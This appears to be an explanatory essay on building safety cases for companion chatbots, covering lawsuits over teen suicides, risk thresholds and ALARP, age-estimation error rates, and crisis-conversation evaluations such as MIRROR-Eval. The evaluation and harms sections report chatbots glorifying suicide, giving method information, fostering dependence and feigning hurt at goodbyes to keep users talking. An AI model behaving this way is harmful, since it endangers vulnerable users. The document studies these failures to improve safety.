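# What a Safety Argument for a Companion Chatbot Should Contain

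## Companion apps and safety cases

A companion app is a chatbot product that sustains a personal relationship with its user. Some companies openly sell such products, including Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, as friends, partners or confidants. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is also a companion app when someone uses it that way, such as by talking to it every night about a failing marriage. The company that offers the app to the public is its provider, whether or not it built the underlying model.

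A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. The method is new to companion apps and awkward to apply to them, because the danger lies in conversation and its effects on a person over weeks or months.

### What the product consists of

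A companion app is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text that generates a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. When a user sends a message, the app's software assembles one long text for the model to continue. This text contains the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), a description of the chatbot's character, notes from earlier conversations (which providers call memory), and the recent exchange, ending with the new message. The model replies in the character's voice, and the app may filter the reply before displaying it. Notifications prompt users to return after an absence. Some apps also offer points, daily login streaks or new clothes for the character.

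Several parties may control these parts. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users wrote most of the characters on Character.AI. A provider may also rent its model from another company, which can change the model. Good results from a test of the bare model are therefore weak evidence about the product, where the same model may be playing a jealous lover and drawing on six months of intimate notes.

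Laws and surveys often define companion products by their marketing. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, rejects this definition as a basis for policy because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design, and also appear in general assistants. The figures it collects support this. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support, which would be more than 35 million people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that about a third of its respondents had turned to a chatbot for emotional support within a year. In related work by the institute, only 5% of people who used chatbots for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

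Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend heavily on the survey question. Pew found in 2025 that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and 9% used Character.AI, while the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% had used an "AI companion". In a British survey, 78% of teenage users named ChatGPT as their preferred companion.

### The harms at issue

Research, press reports and lawsuits return to the same few harms:

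- A chatbot may encourage self-harm or suicide, by endorsing the wish, supplying a method or simply carrying on as before.
- It may reinforce delusions, agreeing with a user's false beliefs until the user stops listening to anyone who doubts them.
- A user may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, withdraw from other people, and grieve when an update alters the character.
- Sexual content may reach children, often as role play.
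- The product may manipulate users to keep them talking or to sell to them, for example by answering a goodbye with a display of hurt.

It is well documented that these things happen to some people, but much less clear how often the chatbot is the cause. JCOTS found little scientific support so far for causal claims about whole populations.

### The lawsuits

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the newspaper Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides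 only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

The parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and allowed 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. By October, Harrison Dupré was describing the suit as settled. The case did not go to trial, so Garcia's account of why her son died remains an allegation.

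In *An Update on Character.ai* (12 October 2026), Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy proceedings and would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which requires proof that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. They also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

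In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case to eleven others, with OpenAI's support and over the Raines' opposition. The plaintiffs who asked for this allege that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency through persistent memory, a humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

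On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their accusations are similar to those the states had recently settled with Meta.

Litigation like this reveals, after a death, what a company knew about a danger, what it did about it, and why it thought that was enough. In a safety case, the company writes down the same things before releasing the product.

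### Where safety cases come from

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). It became famous because of a disaster on 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night crew had probably started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Offshore regulation at the time consisted largely of detailed rules and inspections to check that platforms followed them. A platform could pass inspection even if nobody had worked out how a leak might lead to a fire and then a blocked escape route.

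Cullen's 1990 report recommended that each operator submit a safety case for each installation, and British regulations soon required it. This moved the burden of proof to the operator, who previously had to comply with rules while the regulator looked for breaches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that under a safety case regime, everyone assumes a system is unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

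### How the parts fit together

The main claim sits at the top of a safety case, and everything else in the case must support it. The author breaks it into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can bear directly on each one. The argument explains why the evidence is a good reason to believe the claim. Authors leave this reasoning out surprisingly often. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems because it rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect them.

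A small claim about a crisis hotline message illustrates the pattern. The example app is an invented companion app with 1,000,000 weekly adult users. Its provider has tested what happens when a user announces a suicide plan.

| Part | In the example app |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a user writes that they intend to kill themselves, the next reply carries a crisis hotline message at least 98% of the time. |
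| Scope | The current version, in English, for adults in the United States. |
| Evidence | Testers sent 2,000 such messages. The hotline message appeared in 1,980 of the replies, or 99%. |
| Argument | Clinicians modelled the test messages on real ones, and the testers used the same version as the public, so the rate in real use should be close to the rate in the test. |

Suppose that every test message opened a new conversation, whereas real users tend to write such things after hours of talk. This difference is a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. The 1,980 hotline messages did appear, but the claim may still be false. This defeater is serious because JCOTS cites research in which long conversations caused a chatbot's built-in safeguards to break down.

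An honest safety argument has to include the defeater. The provider can respond to it by repeating the test at the end of long conversations, by redesigning the app so that a separate program checks every message regardless of what came before, or by narrowing the claim to the opening of a conversation and admitting the gap.

Another objection accepts that the claim is true but questions whether it supports the broader claim above it. For example, the message might appear 99% of the time, but most users might swipe it away. If the broader claim is that users in crisis reach help, the display rate does little to support it.

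The hotline example also shows how a safety case differs from similar documents. In a checklist, the provider confirms that the app has a hotline message. In a risk assessment, it names the hazard, estimates its likelihood and severity, and lists the message as a control. A good safety case builds on this work by also arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. In a published safety policy, the company promises that all its products direct people in distress to help. Buhl and colleagues treat AI developers' policies as possible inputs to a safety case, provided the developer also justifies the policies themselves. The company would therefore have to show both that it keeps its promise and that keeping it makes people safe.

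### From catastrophe to everyday harm

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. This work focused on catastrophic harms. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues require the yearly chance that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people to be below one in ten million. They use an inability argument, which holds that the system meets this requirement because it lacks the capability to do such damage even if it tried.

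Feakins and colleagues object that much of this work begins after the model is finished. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one of many steps. The same applies to companion apps. Developers make the choices that matter most (how much the app stores about a person, whether it sends a message when they stay away) long before anyone tests the replies. Critics also have broader doubts about safety cases, mainly that they can give false assurance.

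The inability argument, though, does not carry over, because any fluent chatbot can produce a harmful sentence. A provider has to argue from its safeguards and how often they fail. Assume, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand of the example app's users has a crisis conversation in a given week, one in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis or mania. That makes 1,000 such conversations. If the app responds properly in 99% of them, it still responds badly ten times a week, or about 520 times a year. The provider therefore has to state and defend a failure rate, since it cannot claim that bad responses will never happen.

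Because failures are frequent, a provider can count them as they occur, while the developer of a frontier model must reason about an event that nobody has seen. The personal nature of the harm makes the safety argument harder. A reply that helps one user may make another feel worse, and dependence can grow over months in which no single message was wrong. Tests of what the chatbot says will not detect that. The provider also needs evidence of what happens to its users, many of whom were lonely or unwell before they installed the app.

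Companies hold most of this evidence. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack adequate independent safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting, and it recommends that legislators mandate disclosure. Such a mandate would produce a compelled explanation, which is an account of a product's risks and safeguards that its maker must by law give to a regulator or the public. Lawmakers have begun to demand these explanations from providers of companion apps, for example in Adam's Law. A compelled explanation need not be a safety case, because a provider can meet many legal duties to explain with a completed form, a count of incidents or a copy of its policy, none of which has to include an argument that the product is safe.

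## Safe for whom, from what, and to what standard

No one can check a provider's claim that "our app is safe" unless the provider also says for whom, from what, and how much harm it is willing to accept. Some bad replies are inevitable, so "safe" can only mean "safe enough". The same app may be harmless to a retired teacher who discusses crosswords with it and dangerous to a man in a manic episode. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the risks of companion apps as underexplored but likely to vary by user group, use case and software design.

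The claim "we follow best practice" is easier to check, but it describes the company's conduct, and users can be harmed even when the company is diligent. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes, so its main claim can't be that the company followed a design standard or used state-of-the-art tests. Good practice is strong evidence of safety in an old industry, where decades of accidents have shown which precautions work, but companion apps have no such record. A provider that cites best practice may only be describing what its competitors do.

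### The form of a usable claim

A usable main claim has this form: for these users, in this use, the risk of this harm stays below this level, given these assumptions. The provider of the example app might write, about one harm:

> Over the next three months, fewer than 1 in 100,000 U.S. adults who use the current version for companionship will seriously injure or kill themselves when they would not have done so without the app, provided that the underlying model stays the same and the users really are adults.

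With 1,000,000 users, that allows up to nine people. Turning the rate into a number of people makes it harder to approve without thinking.

A safety argument should first state who the chatbot is for and how it is meant to be used, but people do not always keep to those limits. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who handles misuse or use outside the setting that a safety case assumes. A provider could make its safety claim much easier to defend by restricting it to adults in good mental health, but the claim would then leave out the people most likely to be harmed. The provider would still need to do more than add a sentence to its terms of service, either to keep those people away or to protect them if they use the chatbot anyway.

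The words "who would not have done so without the app" define the harm by comparison, since some users would have injured themselves anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an app as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is stricter. A chatbot that acts jealous and talks its user out of seeing friends may still leave that user better off than having no chatbot, but the provider could have built one that didn't act jealous.

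The acceptable level of risk and the period covered must also be explicit. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Their main claim names the system, covers three months and puts the probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000. A short period also suits companion apps, because their models and features change often.

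Developers of frontier AI rarely commit to such a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that none explicitly set a risk tolerance, so outsiders had to guess it from the developers' choice of safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company for promising "acceptable" risk without defining it, and asked for a stated maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. That method, like the inability argument, is of little use for a companion app.

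A provider will need a separate claim for each harm, since a rate that is tolerable for mild dependence would be far too high for suicide. It may also have to begin with a proxy it can measure directly, such as the share of crisis conversations that get a bad reply. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on proxies. The provider then has to argue that fewer bad replies mean fewer injured people.

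### Four ways to set the level

The simplest method is to fix a maximum acceptable risk in advance. According to the consultancy Risktec, the usual ceiling in hazardous industries is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million counts as broadly acceptable. If the risk is death, the first figure would allow 100 deaths a year among the example app's million users, which few people would accept. The stricter figure would allow one death, but nobody could detect it. Suppose that 150 of the million would die by suicide in an ordinary year anyway, which is close to the American average. Chance alone would move that total by a dozen or so from year to year. A provider could therefore adopt a very strict threshold without any evidence ever being able to show that it had exceeded it.

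Thresholds work better for frequent events such as bad replies, though the provider still has to decide how to treat uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between requiring the average estimate to fall below the threshold and requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and reviewers find 3 bad replies in a random sample of 1,000 crisis conversations. The estimate of 0.3% passes the first test, but the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 0.9%, so the result fails the second. The provider should choose a test before it sees the results, and where lives are at stake it should choose the second.

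Another method is to promise that the app is no worse than a named alternative. Makers of self-driving cars often promise to match a human driver, but Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show that the meaning of this promise depends heavily on which driver is used for comparison. In their example, a new car on empty streets in fair weather easily beats an average that includes 12-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile about fivefold.

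The choice of baseline matters at least as much for a companion app. "No app" is not a neutral baseline, because the provider would have to know whether the user would otherwise have slept, phoned a relative or opened a rival product. If the baseline is another app, the result depends almost entirely on which one. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports sustained harmful behaviour in 77% to 93% of trials with companion apps, and in 10% to 23% with the two safest general assistants. A human friend is awake for fewer hours but can hear slurred speech and come over. Friends also fail one at a time, whereas an update to a chatbot can alter a million relationships overnight. Koopman and Widen have a similar worry about vehicles, where one defective software update could cause a cluster of car crashes.

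They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which the safety benefit of one feature offsets the harm caused by another. A carmaker adds automatic braking, which prevents crashes, and a self-driving feature that causes some, and the car is still safer than the average car on the road. A companion app could likewise combine an excellent crisis feature with notifications that exploit loneliness. Users as a group might be no worse off than without the app, even though the provider could make them safer by deleting the notifications.

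British safety law would catch those notifications because it covers what a company could reasonably have done but didn't. The company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that, under a 1949 judgment against the National Coal Board, a company must take a precaution unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. At the extremes, HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

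If clinicians spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the example app's 1,000 weekly crisis conversations, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, enough work for about seven full-time staff. That is hardly a gross sacrifice for a company with a million users, so the provider should either hire the clinicians or show that their reviews would not help.

In most industries HSE settles such questions by looking at recognised good practice. For a new technology that has none of its own, the company must follow any good practice that applies and then work out from first principles whether it should do more. HSE concedes that there is no simple formula, and that people will still be harmed when a risk is ALARP. The standard's main weakness is that a company could take every practicable precaution and still sell a product that is too dangerous. The company might also try to count the revenue from manipulative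 messages as part of the cost of removing them. Buhl and colleagues describe how other industries keep products that are too dangerous off the market by setting a maximum risk that no product may exceed, requiring ALARP below it, and asking for nothing further once the risk is very low.

Finally, a provider can argue that benefits exceed harms. This standard seems fairer to a product that relieves loneliness, and researchers have begun to run trials that measure both benefits and harms. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. Researchers at the University of York compare relying on an overall balance of risk to average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the average wellbeing of everyone affected. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher who doubts that the public would accept a self-driving car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 additional pedestrians, a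 net saving of 900 lives. Knox and colleagues do not try to weigh serious harm to one person against benefits to others.

### Three hard cases

A widower might talk to the example app for four hours every evening, call it the best part of his day, and stop visiting his sister. A provider that has set a fixed limit on dependence must decide whether he counts towards it. He would if the limit measures hours of use, but not if it measures distress. He may well be better off than he would be with no app, but worse off than he would be with one that encouraged him to see his sister.

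The widower himself thinks the benefits exceed the harms, and his view deserves weight because adults may choose how to spend their evenings. But Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what people want now from serving what they want to want. Their example is handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is also trying to quit. If the widower keeps resolving to cut down and failing, he is like that smoker. If he is still content on reflection, the provider has no good reason to count him as harmed.

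ALARP suits his case best, because the provider can apply it without judging his life. The provider identifies which features make the app hard to leave and estimates what removing them would cost. Stopping the chatbot from acting hurt when he says goodnight, for example, costs little. The main claim about dependence should then cover use that people regret or cannot stop, but not heavy use in itself.

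An app that helps most of its users a little and harms a few gravely is a harder case. Suppose that 900,000 of the example app's users feel slightly less lonely, and that 50 injure themselves in a year who would not have done so without it. The benefits exceed the harms only if slight relief for 18,000 people outweighs one such injury, and no experiment can settle whether it does. Whether the app meets a threshold of 1 in 10,000 depends on which users are counted. Across all one million users, the risk is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. But if all 50 come from a group of 10,000 users who had told the chatbot about earlier suicide attempts, the risk in that group is 1 in 200, which is fifty times the limit.

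The provider should therefore apply its risk ceiling to every group it can identify, especially the most vulnerable, and not only to the average user. Even when the risk to a group is below the ceiling, the provider should still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution, since it knows whom to protect. Benefits can help to justify the residual risk, which remains even when all safeguards work, but mainly when the people who bear the risk also benefit. The provider should not choose the ceiling unchecked. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set such objectives, and that reviewers should assess the choice when a developer makes it.

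An adult who writes horror stories with the app may ask for a character who plans her own death in detail. A provider that has promised "no depictions of self-harm" breaks that promise whenever the app writes such a scene, although nobody is worse off. A provider whose claim is about injury to users can allow the story. A ban would also be a poor fit for ALARP, because HSE's test weighs the company's own money, time and trouble, while the ban would mostly affect adults who lose something they value.

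A user who writes fiction with the chatbot makes the safety argument harder, because someone in crisis may present a real plan as a story. The provider needs evidence that the chatbot can usually tell a real plan from fiction, and that it steps out of the story when it can't. The provider also needs to know that the user is not a minor.

### Are the users adults?

The surveys of teenagers show that many people who want a companion app are children. Age assurance is any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. Verification means checking an official document or record, which is intrusive, so providers have looked for alternatives.

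The lightest age check is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. A child can get past it by lying once. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer partly because it had no age checks.

The app store or the device can also provide a signal about a user's age. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that parents be able to mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and that apps with age-restricted content be required to check for the mark and block the child from that content. Parents would do this once per device, and the app would receive no other information about the family. But because marking is optional, an unmarked phone may belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never marked it, so the provider cannot treat a missing mark as proof that the user is an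 adult. App store ratings can also be wrong. Knox and colleagues write that the Grok app was reportedly rated 12 and over on iPhones when its maker, xAI, added a companion that engaged in sexually explicit role play.

Facial estimation has the best-documented error rates. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates how old the person is. The app compares the estimate with a limit, and the software is then supposed to delete the image. Australia's government funded a large test of such products, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025). The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The trial also measured how often software from six companies wrongly accepted children at an age limit of 16:

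| True age | Wrongly accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |

The trial excluded two other companies for consistently poor performance, and including them would have made these figures worse. The average error for 15-year-olds was about three years, so an age limit of 16 stops few of them. An adults-only app probably stops few 17-year-olds for much the same reason.

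The standard remedy is a buffer. In the trial's example, a service for adults accepts people who appear to be at least 21, refuses those who appear to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for another form of proof. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software with a wider buffer, modelled on the "Challenge 25" rule, under which shops ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. A false positive in this test is an underage person whom the software judges to be 25 or over. In the first results, in 2024, the false positive rate ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best product in a later round achieved 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The buffer probably accounts for most of the difference between this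 rate and the Australian figures. The drawback is that many adults in their early twenties have to prove their age in some other way.

A provider cannot just copy NIST's figure into its safety case, because NIST uses photographs from visa applications, arrests, immigration interviews and border crossings, whereas a teenager at home can adjust the lighting, wear make-up or hold up a picture of an older brother. The tests leave out attempts to fool the camera and the defences against them (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*). A high ranking is also weak evidence, because the order changes with the age limit, the image resolution and the people in the photographs (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results*). The Australian trial found more false positives among users with darker skin, so an app that relies on the software may let in more children from some communities than from others.

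Behavioural inference estimates age from what a person does, such as mentioning homework or going quiet during school hours. A companion app has unusually rich material for this and can keep checking after the user has joined, but by then a child may have been talking to the chatbot for days. The rates above are for faces, so a provider that relies on inference must measure its own errors. *Part 3 of international age assurance systems* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a draft international standard for comparing verification, estimation and inference is open for public comment, so a shared method may be on its way.

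Age checks reduce users' privacy. Ambrose opposes them for all users, and argues that forcing chatbots to collect more personal information is a backwards way to protect children. The concern is greater for a companion app, where a leak could connect a name or a face to sexual fantasies or an account of a suicide attempt. Most vendors in the Australian trial kept no biometric data. But according to its preliminary findings, quoted by Biometric Update, some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age checks. The trial's *Part A Main Report* states that it could not give the participants any clearance on privacy and security. A provider can reduce the intrusion by checking faces on the user's own device, and by requiring strong proof of age only for features such as sexual role play.

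Even a good age check lets some children through. Suppose 100,000 minors try to join the example app and its age check wrongly accepts 5% of them, a rate between NIST's best result and the Australian ones. Then 5,000 would get in. If those turned away could try twice more, with the same 5% chance each time, the total would exceed 14,000.

The 5,000 minors would make up only about half a percent of the app's users, but at the rate assumed for adults, about five of them will have a crisis conversation in any given week with a chatbot tested on adults. The provider therefore needs a claim about the minors it fails to detect. It could argue that the app is safe enough for a 15-year-old until a user has given strong proof of age, or it could set a limit on how many minors get in and justify the harm expected at that limit.

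## Evidence of how the chatbot behaves

Behavioural evidence shows what the chatbot says and does, in tests or in real conversations. Before release, a provider has only tests. Crisis conversations are the hardest thing to test because nobody can ethically ask a suicidal person to try an unproven chatbot, so researchers have a language model play the user.

### How a crisis test works

The comparison of companion apps with general assistants cited earlier comes from MIRROR-Eval, a test by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* describes the test, which starts with a persona, a written profile of an invented person in distress. The researchers wrote six personas, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and drew their troubles from a Singaporean study of people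 who had died by suicide and from a clinical list of warning signs. Each persona has one version at the ideation stage, when the person thinks about suicide but has no plan, and another at the planning stage, when they have a method or a time in mind. Psychologists regard the move from thought to plan as a distinct step that calls for a different response.

A language model, here Gemma 3, then receives the persona as its instructions and writes the user's messages, reacting to the chatbot's replies. The conversation runs for 20 turns through the same public interface customers use. The researchers chose that length after pilot tests of 10 to 30 turns, in which most conversations had settled into a pattern by about turn 15.

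The scoring guide lists nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful behaviours include glorifying suicide, discouraging professional help and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. Each harmful behaviour earns a red flag, and a reply can receive several. Protective behaviour does not cancel harmful behaviour, so a reply that gives a hotline number but also praises a suicide plan still counts as harmful. The guide includes a separate item for whether the chatbot recognised the danger.

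Finally, a second language model acts as the judge. It reads the transcript and applies the rubric to every reply. MIRROR-Eval used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### What MIRROR-Eval found

The researchers tested eight product configurations between May and July 2026. Three were characters on Character.AI (a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist), all running on the app's default model. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of configuration, persona and stage. With six personas and two stages, that made 960 conversations.

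| Configuration | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

As a group, the companion apps did far worse than the general assistants, but Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as Replika, a companion app. The gap was widest in referrals to crisis support. At the ideation stage, the companion apps referred the user in 5% of conversations, compared with 83% for the general assistants. At the planning stage, the figures were 18% and 97%.

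A chatbot ought to become more careful once a user has a suicide plan. GPT-5.5 did, and the share of its conversations with five or more flags fell from 23% to 10%. Replika's average rose from 6 flags to 18. In 71% of planning conversations, the companion apps at least once glorified suicide, encouraged a step towards it or supplied information about a method. In one of these, the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika replied as if she were going to bed.

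A chatbot's ability to detect a crisis was a poor predictor of how well it handled one. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations but received five or more flags in almost as many. A provider's report of how reliably its software detects suicidal users is therefore very weak evidence of what the chatbot tells them next.

Some flags are also more serious than others. The judge flagged GPT-5.5 at least once in 48% of conversations, but most of these flags were for putting itself in the place of human company, and none were for giving information about a method. A provider should therefore report each kind of flag separately.

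### The simulated user and the judge

Mental health practitioners reviewed MIRROR-Eval's personas and prompts, but a simulated user with a realistic profile can still write unrealistic messages. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in VERA-MH, a similar test. Clinicians read 90 simulated conversations and typically rated the realism of the user's communication 3 out of 5. The researchers had told the simulated users how openly to disclose their suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of that openness matched the intended level only 37% of the time. This is a serious weakness because vague hints are the hardest signs for a chatbot to catch, and a test may contain fewer of them than its designers think.

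*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports higher ratings for realism. The study's 27 clinicians judged 80% of the exchanges at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. But they rated single exchanges, and a simulated user may sound natural in each message and still behave oddly over a whole conversation.

The model that judges the transcripts also needs checking. MIRROR-Eval asked six experts whether they agreed with the rubric's definitions. The experts did not score transcripts, so the study does not show how often GPT-5.4 applied the rubric as a clinician would. Two of the six rejected the definition of "substituting professional care". This was also the harmful behaviour that rose most in companion apps at the planning stage, from 2.0 to 5.8 instances per conversation. The researchers revised the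 rubric after this feedback.

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians score each VERA-MH conversation and four AI judges score the same set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judges agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.77 to 0.82. However, the judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians marked as having high potential for harm, which are the ones that matter most. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

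A judge also needs to see enough of the conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm and ran them on four models. Their AI judge classified 37% of the replies as making matters worse. It was given a summary of the scenario but none of the earlier messages, so it could easily misclassify a reply whose meaning depended on them.

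Another weakness of MIRROR-Eval is that OpenAI made both the judge and one of the products tested. Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to judge itself or closely related models, and suggest pooling several judges. Favouritism probably did not decide MIRROR-Eval's main result, because Anthropic's Claude scored better than GPT-5.5 and both were far ahead of the companion apps. But the choice of models can change a score. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced Anthropic's models with an OpenAI model as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed in first place, but its score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. AI judges can distinguish a very bad product from a fairly good one, but they are much less suited to showing that a failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.3%.

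MIRROR-Eval's personas also live in Singapore, and the researchers warn that their Singlish and other local cues may affect models trained mainly on American or European text. The example app's users are American adults, so its provider should keep the method but write new personas.

### Testing the whole product

MIRROR-Eval tested three Character.AI characters and found that they behaved very differently even though the model was the same. At the ideation stage, the bully shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation, while the best friend almost never did. At the planning stage, the best friend was the most likely of the three to supply information about methods. The platform has tens of millions of characters, so a test of three is weak evidence about the rest. A provider with user-made characters should sample them in proportion to how much people talk to them, and also test the characters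 that look most dangerous.

The system prompt can matter as much as the character. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that the model responded appropriately in 63% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and in 90% with the one used on claude.ai, its own chatbot site. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 58% and 96%. A companion app provider that rents one of these models has to write its own system prompt, so it starts from the lower figure. Anthropic encourages such customers to adopt instructions similar to those in the claude.ai prompt.

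The main self-harm tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations modelled on real ones that earlier models handled badly, and they leave out the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. Another set covers conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on that set, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such deliberately difficult material do not represent average use.

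The two companies also assess emotional reliance differently. OpenAI uses an AI judge to score replies, and a reply passes if the judge finds that it broke none of OpenAI's own rules about unhealthy attachment. GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor on the version of this test for users under 18, which OpenAI ran with its protections for teenagers switched on. Anthropic's card reports observations by its experts, who found, for instance, that Sonnet 5 was less likely than the previous model to tell users "I'm not going anywhere".

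Neither card gives a failure rate that a provider could copy into a safety case. Anthropic's figures describe its own test conversations, and the margin of ten percentage points around the 63% suggests fewer than a hundred conversations. OpenAI's figures show whether a model handles difficult cases better than the previous one. A single update can also make a score outdated. On OpenAI's emotional reliance test, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 98.6% and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 94.5%, so the share of failures almost quadrupled.

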